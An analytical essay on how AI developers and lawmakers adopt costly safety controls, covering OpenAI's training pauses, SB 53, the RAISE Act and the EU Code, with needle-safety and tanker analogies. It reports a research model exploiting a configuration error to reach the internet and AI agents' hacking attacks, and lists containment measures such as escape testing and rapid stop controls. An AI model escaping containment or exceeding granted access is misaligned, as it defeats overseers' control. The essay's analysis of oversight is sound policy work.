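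By September, OpenAI was under more pressure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers and a shortage of computing power so severe that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. During a shortage, a pause can cost less if the company can use the idle computers to serve customers, though OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason.

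The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. This time OpenAI found the problem through its own monitoring and stopped work over a much smaller incident, in which a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

On 18 November, OpenAI published an account of its new restrictions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* lists the main ones:

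- Research models train without live internet access.
- OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape from their isolated environments, to find weaknesses.
- A model that gets online sets off an alert to the security team, and its work stops without anyone having to intervene.
- Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Output from the most capable research models also stops if the control system itself fails.
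- Each model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its public release.

These controls take up OpenAI's computing power and time, and training without the live internet may make it harder to teach a model to use real websites. It is less clear that they limit its leaders' discretion much. Under the Preparedness Framework, leaders can reject safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends, subject to oversight by the board. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so this could change.

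During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration. If OpenAI adopts the rule, its staff will have to justify continuing a run rather than find a reason to stop it.

### Do costly controls mostly follow accidents?

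OpenAI's experience fits a common pattern. Character.AI restricted teenagers' conversations after lawsuits over harm to children, and BP began tracking leaks across the company after the Texas City explosion. An accident makes the danger harder to dismiss and helps executives justify the expense to investors and staff.

But the pattern may look stronger than it is, because journalists write about companies that change after a disaster, while companies that install good controls before anything goes wrong get little attention. Anthropic introduced its filters even though no amateur was known to have carried out an attack with a weapon made using its models.

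Accidents, too, often change little. After its accidents at Grangemouth, BP kept rewarding managers at Texas City for low injury rates.

Even when an accident leads a company to act, the new controls may fit that accident better than later ones. OpenAI's restrictions mainly address models that escape or misbehave. They should also help against some other dangers, since a network that is harder for a model to leave may be harder for a thief to use, but they are not a plan for stopping a state from stealing the weights.

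Waiting for accidents is a poor strategy if the first serious one could be catastrophic. It is much better to learn from near misses, provided the company finds them and takes them seriously. This makes monitoring especially valuable, because without it OpenAI might not have known it had a reason for the second pause.

### What three sets of AI rules require

Lawmakers can require a costly control before an accident happens. The main rules for frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The table covers the Code's safety and security chapter and the Act's enforcement powers.

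| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Publication | Safety framework, updated yearly, and a report on each new model | Safety framework and model reports | Full documents go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Testing | Developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and sends the state summaries | Developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risks | Developer must evaluate models for specified risks |
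| Security | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | Much the same | Developer must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers other than states |
| Outside checks | Optional, but developer must disclose whether it used them | Same | Independent evaluation required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
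| Power to stop | None | None | Developer must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes. But a fine of 3% of its yearly revenue would be about $800 million, which could plausibly cost more than a short delay.

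The EU rules are also the only ones of the three that can be used to stop a model. But a developer that signs the Code largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rules' effect depends heavily on whether the Commission is willing to challenge the developer's judgement.

### How the demanding provisions disappeared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American policy research institute CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU Code and two sets of industry proposals. It finds that the most demanding bills failed and the more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law.

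California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires developers to have this shutdown ability.

SB 53, by the same senator, was much lighter. Lawmakers added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. According to the California Legislature, other late changes lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

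New York's law changed in a similar way. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited releases that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes before agreeing to sign, and the legislature enacted them in early 2026, according to MultiState. The final law mainly requires disclosure. An earlier requirement for outside audits had also been dropped, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

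The change to incident reporting matters for weight security because New York counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A foreign government that steals a model and quietly uses it may never cause an injury that anyone can trace to the theft. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders may not learn about the thefts that do count.

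The federal government also settled for a less demanding control than it had considered. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026 that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House considered requiring a review of such models before release. Its June order set up only a voluntary scheme.

This pattern may also have causes other than lobbying. Legislators can more easily write a rule about something companies already do, because they can see what it involves and costs. They may also have doubted that a complete shutdown was practical, or that there were enough qualified auditors.

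One exception is SB 315, a law passed in Illinois that makes outside audits compulsory from 2027. Another is that all the state bills cover the security of model weights, which Anthropic left out of its own legislative proposal. So lawmakers don't simply copy what companies suggest, though requiring companies to describe their security is much weaker than requiring them to reach a particular level.

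Karnofsky had hoped that if politicians wanted strong rules, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and build on them. So far, the American laws have mostly required no more than those practices.

### What a disclosure law can still do

Writing the easy controls into law has some value, because a law can bind companies that are willing to break a promise. Several companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework never did. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses a real problem, since Google DeepMind and xAI gave no reasons when they weakened the wording of their frameworks in 2025.

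SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The threat of fines makes these promises more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, since vague promises are hard to break.

Companies can respond to legal requirements by keeping their stricter promises in a separate document. OpenAI now has one document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and another for its own approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the other document may define catastrophic risk differently and describe practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has also written a separate, shorter framework for California. Companies have sensible reasons to separate legal duties from experimental practices, but doing so leaves them freer to change the more demanding document.

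Enforcement has barely begun in New York. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said the state could still require a kill switch. In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Regulators with specialist staff may do better than the New York City department that found one possible violation of the city's hiring law where state auditors found 17.

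### Safer needles and stronger ships

Laws in older industries have gone well beyond disclosure, and researchers have measured some of the results. In the 1990s, American nurses and other hospital workers often pricked themselves with used needles, which can transmit HIV and hepatitis. Manufacturers already sold needles that retract or cover themselves after use. These cost more, and many hospitals relied on training and careful disposal instead.

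The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act of 2000 required employers to consider safer devices every year, use them where appropriate, consult the staff who would use them, and keep a log of injuries. Elayne Phillips, Mark Conaway and Janine Jagger studied injury rates at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. Rates had been rising before the law took effect in 2001, fell by about 38% that year, and stayed well below the old level.

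The study had no comparison group of hospitals not covered by the law, and some states had already passed similar rules. But gradual improvements in training can't easily explain such a sudden fall.

The law worked less well in operating theatres. In a related study, Jagger and colleagues found that injuries fell by almost 32% elsewhere in hospitals but rose by 6.5% in surgery. Stitching needles and scalpels cause most of surgeons' injuries, and surgeons have a lot of say over which instruments they use. A hospital could buy safer syringes for its wards without asking a surgeon to change technique. The difference suggests that the law was better at getting hospitals to pay for new equipment than at getting professionals to change the instruments they chose.

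A major accident can lead lawmakers to require a costly control. In 1989, the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The ship had a single hull, so only one layer of steel separated the oil from the rocks. The United States had proposed double bottoms for tankers at international meetings in the 1970s, without success. A year after the spill, Congress required double hulls on new tankers that trade in American waters.

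Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin later estimated that double hulls reduced average spill size by 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in barge accidents. They compared only accidents, so their estimates don't show whether double hulls prevented any.

Owners could keep some older ships in service until 2015, 25 years after the law passed. This long phase-in made an expensive change affordable but left part of the danger in place for years. After further tanker disasters off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002, governments brought the international deadlines forward.

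Both laws required something an inspector could check by looking. Both also applied to competitors, so the expense didn't put a hospital or shipowner at a disadvantage. AI controls change faster than ships do, but the needle law is a useful model because it required employers to keep reviewing new devices and didn't name a particular one.

### When a rule asks for a stronger action

A broader kind of rule calls for a stronger control but lets the organisation choose which one. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that every review of a harmful hospital event produce at least one strong or medium action.

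Requiring at least one medium or strong action would have changed little in the Australian investigations that Bowditch and colleagues studied, because only about 10% of them proposed weak actions alone. A team could usually satisfy the rule by proposing to review a policy, which counts as a medium action. The rule would probably have affected many more reviews in Hong Kong, where 82% of recommendations were weak.

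A rule requiring a strong action would be harder to satisfy, since about 80% of the Australian investigations had none. Some incidents have no practical strong remedy, so a team might buy unnecessary equipment or stretch the definition of a strong action to comply. Visible involvement by leaders, for example, counts as a strong action but may not fix anything. A better rule might let the team explain why no strong action would help, and have someone outside the department check the explanation.

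Process safety law has a similar weakness. Since 1992, American refineries have had to analyse their hazards, keep equipment in good condition and audit their own compliance every three years. The Texas City refinery had been subject to these rules for 13 years when it exploded. Regulators had rarely carried out the detailed inspections needed to tell whether a hazard analysis had led to safer equipment.

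### Money, delay and discretion

These remedies have worked most reliably when the cost of a control was money. Anthropic paid for filters after writing a standard, OpenAI paid for monitoring after an accident, and shipowners paid for double hulls because the law required them. A requirement works best when people can check the result and competitors have to pay too.

There is much less evidence on delay. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks and 12 days, although its largest run was on hold for longer. They show that a company under commercial pressure will accept a delay of weeks after an alarming event, but not that it would wait for a year. During a longer delay, a company is more likely to worry that competitors will overtake it, and one company's policy can't solve that problem. OpenAI now asks governments to help set the pace of the whole industry. Its *Democratic governance of frontier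 AI, part II* also asks them to require developers and others to secure their systems.

Liability could affect all three costs, because a court can award damages and order a company to change its practices. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the summer's attacks. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate monitoring and put growth before safety (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

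The suit came three months after OpenAI's first pause, so it can't have caused that pause, though fear of such a suit might have contributed. Liability can also make companies more secretive if lawyers expect every admission to become evidence. A law that requires incident reports and protects honest ones could reduce that secrecy.

Companies are most reluctant to adopt controls that limit their own discretion. The clearest case of an AI company accepting such a limit is OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI wanted to restructure its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan in court. They used that leverage before the restructuring went ahead.

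That kind of leverage is powerful but rare, because companies seldom restructure. Requiring developers to renew a licence before each major training run or release would create it regularly, but would also delay harmless models and give the licensing agency a great deal of power.

Officials also need information to enforce the agreements they negotiate. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the attacks with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, California secured a promise about how directors will make safety decisions but can't see the records that would show whether the directors keep it.
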